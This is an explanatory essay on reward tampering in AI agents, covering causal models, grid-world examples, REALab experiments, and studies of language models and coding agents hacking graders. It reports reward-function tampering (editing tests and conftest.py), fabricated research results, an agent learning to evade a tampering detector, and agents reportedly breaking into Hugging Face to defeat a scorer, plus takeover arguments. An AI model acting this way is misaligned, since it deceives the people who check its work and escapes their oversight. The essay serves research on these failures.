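An agent that can't change its reward function may still be able to change the information the function receives, as with the wax apricot. In their account of reward-input tampering, Everitt and colleagues restate the 2016 problem in causal terms, as one in which an agent can change how observations depend on the world.

### The link between the world and the observation

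Everitt and colleagues start from a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model in which actions change the state of the world $S_t$ but the agent receives only an observation $O_t$. They add a variable, written here as $\omega_t$, for the link between the features that matter to the task and the observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\omega_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t).$$

For a camera above a goal area, $S_t$ includes the objects in the area, and $\omega_t$ determines how they appear in the image. The agent tampers when it pushes $\omega_t$ outside the range the designers intended.

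An action can now raise the next reward in two ways:

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2, \qquad A_1 \rightarrow \omega_2 \rightarrow O_2 \rightarrow R_2.$$

The designers want the agent to increase its reward by changing the state, but it could also do so by changing the link between the state and the observation. The same observation gives the same reward, whichever method produced it. A standard reinforcement learner may therefore have an instrumental goal to change the link.

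Holding a picture in front of the lens counts as tampering even though the camera works as built. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, so the image depends on the full state of the world in the same way as before, but it no longer depends on the diamond. Removing the diamond would previously have removed it from the image, and now it would make no difference. As with reward-function tampering, the physical facts alone don't determine whether this is tampering, and someone has to specify which features count.

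Scoring the future with the current reward function removes the incentive to rewrite that function. The first version of the paper explains why it is harder to do the same with the link, which would mean scoring future states as the present, untampered camera would show them. The reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, which the agent can run on any input. But the designers don't have a program that computes the link, which takes a state of the world as its input.

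### Fake diamonds in a small grid

In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of its position. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest observation of the goal area. Each visit to one special tile adds a fake diamond to part of the agent's view, and another tile adds fake rocks. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to the lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, all of them disappear.

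The grid contains one real diamond. The agent can deliver it by stepping up and then right, and then receives a reward of 1 at every step. But it gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. If all four visible tiles lie in that area, the reward function counts four diamonds although there may be none.

The length of the episode affects which plan earns more reward. Suppose tampering takes ten steps. Honest delivery earns more in a 12-step episode (10 versus 8), but tampering earns more in a 13-step episode (12 versus 11). An agent trained only on the shorter episodes could behave well without having a goal about real diamonds.

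### Shared and separate observations

In this grid, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation, so the fake diamonds also cover the agent's view and might hide a rock in its way. In the diagram, the observation affects later rewards through the agent's next action, which gives the agent some reason to keep the observation accurate. Giving the reward function its own camera makes the incentive to tamper stronger, because the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going.

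Having the agent and the reward function share observations discourages tampering only if tampering deprives the agent of information it needs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, includes a grid where one tile replaces the reward in every percept with about $10^{16}$. This overwrites only the reward, so the agent can still use the rest of each percept.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent differs because its goal depends on its observations as a whole, so the delusion box has to replace them. If something in the environment could alter the agent's program, the agent would need accurate information to protect itself. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue its goal honestly or to find a safe state first and then use the box. It might reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The need for information may therefore only delay the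 tampering, and the agent's preparations could themselves be dangerous.

People who judge an agent's work usually have separate observations too. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses an assistant that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without fully knowing them. Even this assistant can have three reasons to interfere with what she observes. The first is to communicate something that only it knows, as when it hides a rotten apricot so that she picks the good one. The second is to learn her preferences from how she responds to the altered observations. This reason applies if she chooses by immediate reward, but not if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she prefers. The third arises when she makes irrational decisions.

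In the experiments, an assistant with more private information had a stronger incentive to interfere, although interfering destroyed information useful to the human. These results complicate the idea of an intended range for $\omega_t$. A rule against all influence on her observations would stop the wax apricot but also some helpful communication.

### Rewarding the whole history

A history-based reward function receives the complete record of actions and observations rather than only the latest observation, so it can take into account how a picture of a diamond came about. Everitt and colleagues claim that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, then some history-based reward function avoids reward-input tampering.

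The proof is short. A deterministic policy $\pi^*$ prescribes exactly one action for each history, so the record shows whether the agent has followed it. Let $h_i$ be the history up to the observation at time $i$, and define

$$R(h_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_i = \pi^*(h_i) \text{ for every } i < t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that always follows $\pi^*$ receives the maximum reward and, by assumption, performs the task. An agent that departs from $\pi^*$ to tamper receives no reward from then on, whatever its camera shows. In the grid, such a reward function could reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping.

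The function is useless in practice because its designer must already have a policy that does the task, and could program the agent to follow it. Designers use reinforcement learning because they want the agent to find a good policy itself, so they need a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it. A function for the grid could give no reward for diamonds that appear after the agent visits the fake-diamond tile. In a larger world, the designer would have to anticipate every similar trick, as with Dewey's observation-utility agent.

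The assumption that a suitable policy exists can also fail. If the diamond's position varies and no observation reveals it, a deterministic policy can't reliably deliver the diamond. A history-based reward function also doesn't prevent its own replacement, because it can't penalize the agent once another function is in place. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine history-based rewards with the methods against reward-function tampering.

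### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Hibbard's earlier proposal computes utility from what the agent has inferred about the world. In Hibbard's design, the agent looks for the program $q$ that best explains its history $h$, with a preference for short programs:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,2^{-|q'|}.$$

The program has internal states that represent the environment. Since the agent can't be sure which of them occurred, it averages over the possible sequences $z$:

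$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

If the agent has taped a fake diamond to its lens, an accurate model attributes the diamond in the image to the fake. Sequences with a real diamond then get little weight, so the fake adds almost nothing to the utility. The model has to take account of the agent's actions as well as its observations, because otherwise it couldn't represent the taping. Hibbard points out in his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agent infers its model from the entire history, so a utility function defined on the model is also a function of the entire history.

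Hibbard works through two examples with a delusion box. In one, the agent directly observes a variable that is either true or false, unless it uses the box to overwrite the observation. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action correctly predicted the variable. It can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average is

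$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

If the agent keeps the delusion box on, it can no longer follow the variable and its average falls to 0.5. In the other example, the relevant variable never appears in the observations, and the agent has to infer it from two other variables. The usual pattern breaks with a 1 per cent probability at each step, so old observations gradually lose their value and the agent has to keep watching.

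This reason to keep watching disappears in a deterministic environment. Once the agent has an accurate model, it can predict everything without further observations, so neither avoiding the box nor using it brings any extra utility, and the agent should be indifferent to it.

The examples only partly support the proposal. In both, the environment changes independently of the agent's actions, so the agent only has to predict the variable. They show that an agent can value accurate information, but neither includes a choice between making a real diamond and a fake one. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

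A designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's solution is to write specifications that the agent later matches to structures in the model. In the example with the unobserved variable, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which fits exactly one variable in the correct model. For a utility function about John Smith's health, the specification might include his name, address and photographs. Hibbard assumes that the agent has an algorithm for finding the matching structures and doesn't discuss how it works.

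A specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and what it matches may change as the model improves. Hibbard concedes that the approach won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects it to work in the physical world, where designers can make sound assumptions. He takes for granted the algorithm that would have to solve the ontology identification problem.

Even a correct match doesn't help if the function scores the wrong part of the world. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter separate the state of an agent's sensors from everything else, which they call the inner state. If utility depends only on the inner state, corrupting a sensor doesn't by itself increase utility. But an agent that is still learning its utility function may consider functions that also depend on the sensors, and some of these directly reward self-delusion. For example, what a camera shows is part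 of the world, so a function that rewards the camera showing four diamonds can be satisfied by putting a picture in front of the lens.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues develop Hibbard's idea for agents that plan with a predictive model. Such a model often condenses the agent's history into a belief state $B_t$, which contains what the agent needs to predict future observations. This might be a list of probabilities for possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. A belief-based reward function takes it as input:

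$$R_t = R(B_t;\theta).$$

Observations now affect the reward only by informing the agent's beliefs. Corrupting those beliefs would be like entering the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which can make a person believe that the world is perfect. According to the first version of the paper, the agent wouldn't do this to get more reward, because it chooses its actions using its current beliefs about the future. Expecting to become deluded doesn't make it expect more diamonds.

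A simple case shows the same thing. Let $D$ mean that there is a diamond in the goal area at some later time, and let the reward then be the probability that the agent assigns to $D$. If the agent remembers its actions and updates its beliefs correctly, its expected reward under a policy $\pi$ is

$$E[P(D \mid h) \mid \pi] = P(D \mid \pi).$$

The agent can raise its expected future belief that there is a diamond only by making a diamond more likely. Taping a picture of a diamond to the camera lens doesn't do this, because the agent takes the tape into account when it sees the picture.

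The reward function also has to interpret the belief state, and different models may encode the same belief differently. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that there is a diamond in the goal area. One predictive model represents this belief as (0.9, 0.1), with the probability of a diamond first, and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9), with that probability second. A function that rewards the first number gives 0.9 under the first model and 0.1 under the second. After a switch to the second model, the agent would gain by removing diamonds.

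Further training or tampering could cause such a switch. A TI-considering agent, which takes later changes to its objective into account, may try to preserve its predictive model even if retraining would improve it, though it could accept the new model if someone adjusted the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current model will remain in place, so it has no instrumental goal to influence later models. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

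The TI-ignoring design removes the incentive to interfere with retraining, but it doesn't translate the reward function into the new model's terms. If retraining swaps the two numbers and nobody corrects the function, the agent will start removing diamonds. Designers would have to find the representation of a diamond again after every such change.

### Reading the belief state correctly

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve reward-input tampering only if the reward function can accurately infer from the agent's belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. For example, the agent could know that the diamonds are fake while the function interprets its belief state as a belief that they are real.

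High average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose the agent chooses among 1000 plans, and the reward function correctly reads the belief states that 999 of them lead to. The best of those 999 earns 0.8. The remaining plan produces no diamond, but the function misreads the resulting belief state and gives it a 1. The agent chooses that plan because it searches for the highest reward. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) similarly warns that "merely statistically decent object recognition" could lead back to wireheading.

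Everitt and colleagues offer one reason for optimism. If an agent has no incentive to alter its predictive model, the relation between states of the world and its belief states stays stable, so someone could in principle learn to interpret those belief states. This can still be hard, because the designers need something like the honest reporter in the guarded-diamond problem, and labelled examples may again fail to distinguish a belief about the diamond from a belief about what a person would see.

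The first version of the paper also notes that, in practice, a search for good plans often finds ones that look good only because of errors in the predictive model. It suggests that these failures may be less dangerous than tampering because they usually leave the agent ineffective. An agent that tampers successfully may remain highly capable while pursuing the wrong goal.

### When observations never reveal progress

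A belief state can't contain information that the agent's history doesn't provide. If the task is to leave a coin heads up in a sealed box, and the agent never learns which side was up at the start, the probability it assigns to heads stays at one half whatever it does, so a reward based on that belief can't distinguish success from failure.

Training a model solely to predict observations encourages it to represent progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. The fake-diamond grid meets this condition because the agent first sees the objects clearly and can later remove the fakes. A good predictor therefore has to keep track of the real diamonds behind them.

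When evidence is available, the reward can encourage the agent to look for it, depending on the confidence threshold the designers choose. Suppose the agent is 80 per cent sure that it has delivered a diamond, and the function gives a reward of 1 only if the agent is at least 95 per cent sure. Without checking, the agent gets nothing. If a check would settle the question, checking has an expected reward of 0.8, so the agent checks. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the agent would get 1 without checking and would still expect only 0.8 from checking, so it would do better not to check.

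A permanent delusion box is a harder case because all the agent's later observations come from the simulation. Training on prediction then does little to make a model keep representing the real room, so its belief state may describe only the simulated one. The map that Taylor and colleagues proposed failed on state C for this reason. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the best reward functions may use both the history and the belief state. Here the history could help because it still contains the action by which the agent entered the box, provided the reward function interprets that action correctly.

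There appears to be no published experiment with belief-based rewards. Everitt and colleagues provide pseudo-code and leave testing for later work. Hibbard wrote a program for one of the examples, but it contains no agent. The program searches 1458 candidate sets of rules, and only the correct rules, which appear twice in equivalent forms, reproduce the observed pattern. This supports the claim that an agent could identify the right model in a world of three variables, where a one-line description is enough to find the variable that matters.

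## Reward tampering in trained systems

Belief-based rewards remain untested, but since 2020 researchers have run many experiments in which a trained system can tamper with its reward. Ordinary simulators prevent this by sending the reward through a channel that no action in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a 3D environment that has no such channel.

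### Rewards stored in movable blocks

In REALab, the reward passes through a register, which is usually a pair of blocks in the same room as the agent. A supervising program writes the reward by setting the distance between the blocks, and the agent's learning algorithm reads it from that distance. The agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object. Moving the block that the program repositions for each reward corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other block corrupts all later readings as well. The researchers judge the agent by the true reward, which is separate from the register.

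Moving the blocks is closest to reward-function tampering. The program that scores the room still receives accurate information, but the agent has altered the mechanism that turns a score into a reward.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several agents in this environment. Small apples were worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small apples first. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

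Their remedy, decoupled approval, separates the action an agent takes from the action it receives feedback about. A supervisor rates actions by their overall consequences, and the agent optimizes only this immediate approval. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

For example, suppose the supervisor rates gathering apples 1 and pushing a block −1, and pushing a block adds 10 to the next feedback. An agent that gets feedback on the action it takes observes 1 for gathering and 9 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, and each is equally likely to be gathering or pushing. Feedback on gathering is then 1 half the time and 11 half the time, for an average of 6. Feedback on pushing is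 −1 or 9, for an average of 4. The 2-point difference matches the difference between the supervisor's ratings.

The general argument is similar. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the supervisor's true rating, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The vector $\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which to adjust the policy to make $k$ more likely. The expected update is

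$$E\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big].$$

The term with $c$ disappears because $c$ depends on the action taken, which is independent of $k$, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)$ is zero. The proof only works if tampering shifts every answer by the same amount. It would not apply if an agent could persuade the supervisor to approve of block-pushing in particular.

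| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

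The agent with a secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent rate presumably reflects accidental contact. The best decoupled agent had the same rate. The ordinary approval agents, which ignore future feedback, tampered only when they came across a register while gathering apples.

The detector worked well until an agent trained against it. On a separate standard agent, it caught every episode that contained tampering. The agent that received the penalty eventually learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered in 46 per cent of episodes without the detector stopping it. A monitor for language models later showed the same weakness when the models learned to hack only in ways it could not detect.

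The decoupled agents received approval from a network trained on the true rewards, which helped them considerably. A human supervisor would have to judge which actions lead to good results, and would often be wrong. Each result also averages only two training runs.

These experiments show which behaviour a learning algorithm reinforces, but not that the standard agent had any concept of reward. Moving the blocks increased its reward throughout training, so habit alone would explain its behaviour. Researchers could test this by storing the reward in another object, telling the agent about the change, and observing whether it went to that object or to the old blocks.

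### Reward, a passed test or a habit

Language models make such a test more practical because researchers can tell them new information. Suppose a coding model edits a test file so that its faulty program passes. The model may be pursuing reward and believe that passing earns it. Its goal may instead be for the program to pass, regardless of reward. Or it may edit test files out of habit, because this often worked in training.

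| New information | If the model pursues reward | If it pursues a pass | If it has a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward no longer depends on this test | Stops editing | Keeps editing | Keeps editing |
| A different file now decides both the pass and the reward | Edits the new file | Edits the new file | Edits the old file |

A real model may combine these motives, and the dominant one may vary with the task. Most studies report only how often a model cheats, and any of the three motives can explain that rate.

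Denison and colleagues' *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward function without being trained to do so. They trained models on a sequence of environments that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, puts the rate of tampering in the new environments below 1 per cent. Denison and colleagues retrained the models not to game their environments and trained them to be harmless, but neither step eliminated the tampering.

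This is a clear case of reward-function tampering. The models had never practised rewriting reward functions, so a habit of doing so can't explain it. A broader habit of taking any available shortcut could, as could a weak pursuit of reward that other training usually overrides. The low rate is evidence against a strong and consistent pursuit of reward, because a model that had that goal and understood the code should have rewritten it almost every time. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could make the same code easy to edit but remove its effect on the reward.

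The review's main criticism is that the training sequence was artificial and may not arise in ordinary development. It also criticizes the prompts and vague definitions in Bondarenko and colleagues' 2025 study of specification gaming in reasoning models, and calls that study's conclusion only weakly plausible.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) repeated Denison and colleagues' sequence of five tasks with a smaller model, gpt-4o-mini. The original training method, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, produced no reward tampering. In two of three runs, the researchers stopped after the second task, which concerned flattery, because gaming did not spread to later tasks. The model sometimes overwrote its reward function after a different form of training, in which it could make several attempts in a row, using earlier results to reach a reward threshold. Reward tampering therefore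 depends on the training method, and perhaps also on the model.

### Coding agents and the tests they must pass

Most of the later evidence comes from coding agents, because their work is usually scored by programs that they can often access. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several ways such agents cheat. The table sorts four of them by the definitions of Everitt and colleagues, assuming that the altered files in the first two cases affect the score.

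| Behaviour | Kind |
|---|---|
| Altering the program that runs the tests | Reward-function tampering |
| Altering the tests or their expected results | Reward-function tampering |
| Writing code that works only on the visible tests | Specification gaming |
| Finding and copying a published solution | Specification gaming |

Many studies call all of these reward hacking, so a high rate of reward hacking does not necessarily mean that a model has tampered with anything.

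*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model engaged in specification gaming without tampering with the program that scored its answers. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The scoring program checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and earlier ones wrong. During 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the model's reward rose while the share of fully correct answers fell.

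Here too, a habit of copying the hint is enough to explain the result. The researchers had already trained the model on a mixture in which 30 per cent of the answers were hacks, and the checker rewarded hacks as much as correct answers. A correction based on occasional full checks made the answers more accurate, even when the researchers checked only a quarter of them.

Some scoring systems are much harder to tamper with. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested fourteen models on long engineering tasks and found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 of 2912 trials, or 1.3 per cent. To hide changes it had made outside its permitted area, one agent edited the program that collected its changes. Tampering with the grader never raised a score, because the final check used its own clean copy of the code and tests. Eight attempts did earn credit before the researchers set those scores to zero. An agent can still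 exploit gaps in what the tests check, even when a clean copy prevents it from rewriting them.

Rates vary greatly between evaluations. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result of METR's capability test depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using forbidden strategies, so its measure combines tampering and gaming. For example, the model hid code in intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests without changing the tests.

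In its documentation of the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results". If a grader relies on a research report for information about an experiment, an invented result is close to reward-input tampering, because the grader works as designed but its information no longer depends on the experiment.

More capable models don't always cheat more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on problems with clear instructions. But among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as capability rose. The more capable models may have been more honest, or they may have had less need to cheat because they could solve more of the problems. The paper could not rule out that they would still hack on harder tasks.

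Impossible tasks partly avoid this ambiguity, because no model can complete them honestly. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest, reports results from Anthropic's tests of two of its models, with and without an instruction not to hack.

| Model | Impossible coding tasks | With the instruction | Impossible computer-use tasks | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
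| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

A habit that ignored instructions could not explain Mythos Preview's lower rates. But the instruction both changes what earns a reward and conveys what people want, so the drop fits both a model that tries to satisfy a grader and one that cares somewhat about its instructions.

Most of these evaluations tested finished models without training them further, so a higher score brought no reward in the strict sense. A model that cheats anyway may be aiming to pass, repeating behavior that was rewarded in training, or mistaking the evaluation for training.

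### When reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues). Emergent misalignment means that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks where those hacks worked. The tasks came from Anthropic's own training process. The model was told about the hacks in synthetic documents resembling ordinary web pages and papers in some runs, and in the prompt in others. It learned to hack and then also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming scores, including through deception and sabotage.

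One of the hacks involved a configuration file, conftest.py, which can change how a test program reports its results. This is reward-function tampering.

Preventing the hacks, giving the model more varied safety training, and inoculation prompting each reduced the wider misbehaviour. An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, forbidding the hacks while training still rewarded them made the wider misbehaviour worse.

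A narrow habit of altering test reports doesn't explain sabotage elsewhere, and the pursuit of reward doesn't explain sabotage that earns none. The effect of the prompts suggests that the sabotage depends on how the model interprets the hack. A model that cheats against instructions may learn that it is the kind of system that disobeys, while one that has permission may learn only a way to do the task. Researchers can test this with inoculation prompting, which keeps the hack and its reward the same and changes only whether the model has permission.

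In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the study with four open models of different sizes. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. When only synthetic documents described the hacks, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two gpt-oss models didn't.

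The wider misalignment was inconsistent. In one run with the documents, the smaller Olmo model scored 12.8 per cent overall for misalignment, mostly because it framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test. On three other tests in that run, its rates were between 2.5 and 5.5 per cent. Comparison runs in which hacks didn't work also drifted slightly towards misalignment, which makes this increase harder to interpret. The larger Olmo model had a lower score but a clearer increase over its comparison run.

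In two of the four models, training on the synthetic documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning took place, although Anthropic had found no such effect. Some of the misalignment that appears to come from reward hacking may therefore come from training on documents about it. Anthropic's models and training environments differ from the open ones, and Golechha and colleagues could not determine which difference mattered.

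Another group of researchers left out the documents and trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could hack. Both learned to cheat and then also cheated on some new tasks. Before cheating, gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both models scored close to zero on nearly all of the misalignment tests, and forbidding the hacks in strong terms made no difference.

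These models also often failed to look for hacks in unfamiliar settings. In a maze task, they could have found and exploited the file that computed their reward, but they rarely searched for it. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but not a general drive for reward. This is good evidence for the habit explanation in these two models. The researchers acknowledge that the training may have been too weak to produce such a drive, and the models may not have been capable enough to find less obvious hacks.

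*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) again found that misalignment rose when models began to hack. Inoculation prompts reduced it to about the level of models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also used synthetic documents to teach a model that hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model defended this belief even in debates, but the belief did not provide the protection that the prompts did. A model's stated beliefs about reward hacking may therefore be a poor guide to how training on hacks will change it.

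### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The most direct test of whether a model follows its grader is to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss-120b in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

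In a preliminary version, the researchers taught models what a single authority preferred. This failed because the models assumed that other authorities wanted the same thing. For example, after reading that EU law favoured a certain coding style, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The final method therefore uses two authorities with conflicting preferences.

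Suppose $f$ is the use of double quotation marks in code and $\neg f$ is the use of single ones. One copy of the model reads thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the developer $D$ prefers $\neg f$. Another copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

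A positive gap means the model favours what the grader wants. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points. The documents describe what each authority wants, not how AI models behave, so they give the copies no example to imitate. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

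They then applied it to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capabilities, not safety. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. In another task, a model had promised to be honest but could complete its assignment only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
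|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. A fixed habit of finishing tasks, or a goal of finishing the task for its own sake, would have led the late version to break its promise in both conditions. The result is therefore strong evidence that this version acted on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't establish whether the model wanted reward as an end or as a means to something else, a distinction Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not make. It also doesn't establish whether the model wanted the grader's approval or the reward signal itself. Researchers could investigate that by letting a model obtain the reward signal without satisfying the grader.

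Training on reward hacking raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. This is compatible with the finding that the model learned only a set of tricks, because a model can follow a grader's known preferences and still do little to discover those of an unfamiliar grader.

The method has limits. The beliefs were false, and the models didn't always recall them during a task. The documents also made honesty more prominent, so after reading them even the early version broke fewer promises in both conditions. The results mainly cover coding tasks and versions of o3 that the public never used, so they don't show how strongly the released model followed its grader.

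OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised increased during the capabilities training of o3 and newer models, in games as well as in tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose to satisfy the grader. The researchers selected this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often models do this.

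A model may also take its grader into account without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to hack from those that aren't. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than a written remark about graders, because the intervention shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

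### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. The agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

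Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark, and they often recognized this. They also wrongly believed that a correct answer would not be enough, because the scorer would check how they had reached it. They wanted a general way to make the scorer pass them. Some of their plans involved changing the scoring, which would have been reward-function tampering. Others involved falsifying the evidence they expected the scorer to examine, which would have been reward-input tampering.

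The pursuit of a passing score explains much more of this behaviour than a fixed habit does, because the agents developed new plans over several days and revised them as they learned more about the scorer. But some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others, which we would not expect if they cared only about their own scores. METR attributes the agents' decision to join the attack partly to a general inclination to help their peers. Some of the agents that took these risks also believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

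METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. They analysed more than a thousand very long records, relying heavily on AI systems that were often unreliable. They could not run new tests on the main model involved, and the scope of their investigation did not include how its training had led to this behaviour. The agents' written reasoning is good evidence of what they were trying to do, but it is not enough to tell whether they valued the score itself or expected something to follow from it. A more informative test would be to give the same model an impossible task and convince it that nobody would record the score. If it still tried to deceive the scorer, expecting a reward could not fully explain its behaviour.

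## Whether training can direct a system at distant objects

A model whose goal isn't a high recorded score may have the goal of completing the task, or only of making its output look right. A camera image of a diamond is proximal (near the system in the causal chain), and the diamond is distal (far from it). To give a system an environmental goal through training, designers need the training to produce a goal about the distal object.

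### The argument in "AGI Ruin"

In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect highly capable AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) argues from four premises that designers have no known way to use training to direct a system at distant objects.

He starts from the claim that training signals depend on percepts, so fooling people can earn the same reward as doing what they wanted, as with the wax apricot. *AGI Ruin* adds that no webcam image guarantees that the world behind it is safe. Simulators are one exception, because a program can compute the reward from the true state of the simulated world. Training there avoids false rewards, but the system must then transfer its goal to the real world, whose true state no program can read.

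Another premise is that proximal and distal goals can fit the same training record. In Demski's bridge example, penalizing known fakes doesn't rule out the goal "whatever gets rewarded".

Yudkowsky also holds that no known method makes training select the distal goal, though he allows that a system's goal might point at something in the environment by accident, as people's goals partly do. Even so, the proximal goal may not be the more likely result. When two goals fit the training data equally well, the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily. A network that already has a concept of diamonds may learn to use that concept more easily than it learns to model a camera, a trainer and a reward signal.

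Finally, a more capable system can satisfy the proximal goal without the distant one, by faking results that a weaker system has to achieve. More training may not correct the goal. According to *AGI Ruin*, a wrong belief leads to failed predictions, which training corrects, but a wrong goal that still earns reward produces no such error. The premise about capability matters most if the system's goal was proximal from the start. An agent that already wants real diamonds could use its greater abilities to detect fakes, and would have a reason to protect its goal.

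The argument doesn't require the system to pursue reward. Yudkowsky says elsewhere in the list that training hard on a precise objective doesn't put that objective into the system. If training makes a system pursue its reward, the goal is proximal; otherwise, the system has a goal nobody chose. This is a good argument that designers can't yet rely on training to give a system a distal goal. Predicting disaster requires further premises, especially Yudkowsky's claim that people will get only one try with a system capable of killing them.

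### An agent that tests what its reward is about

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably take control of its own reward. They consider an agent that learns its goal from rewards and plans in an environment it doesn't fully know.

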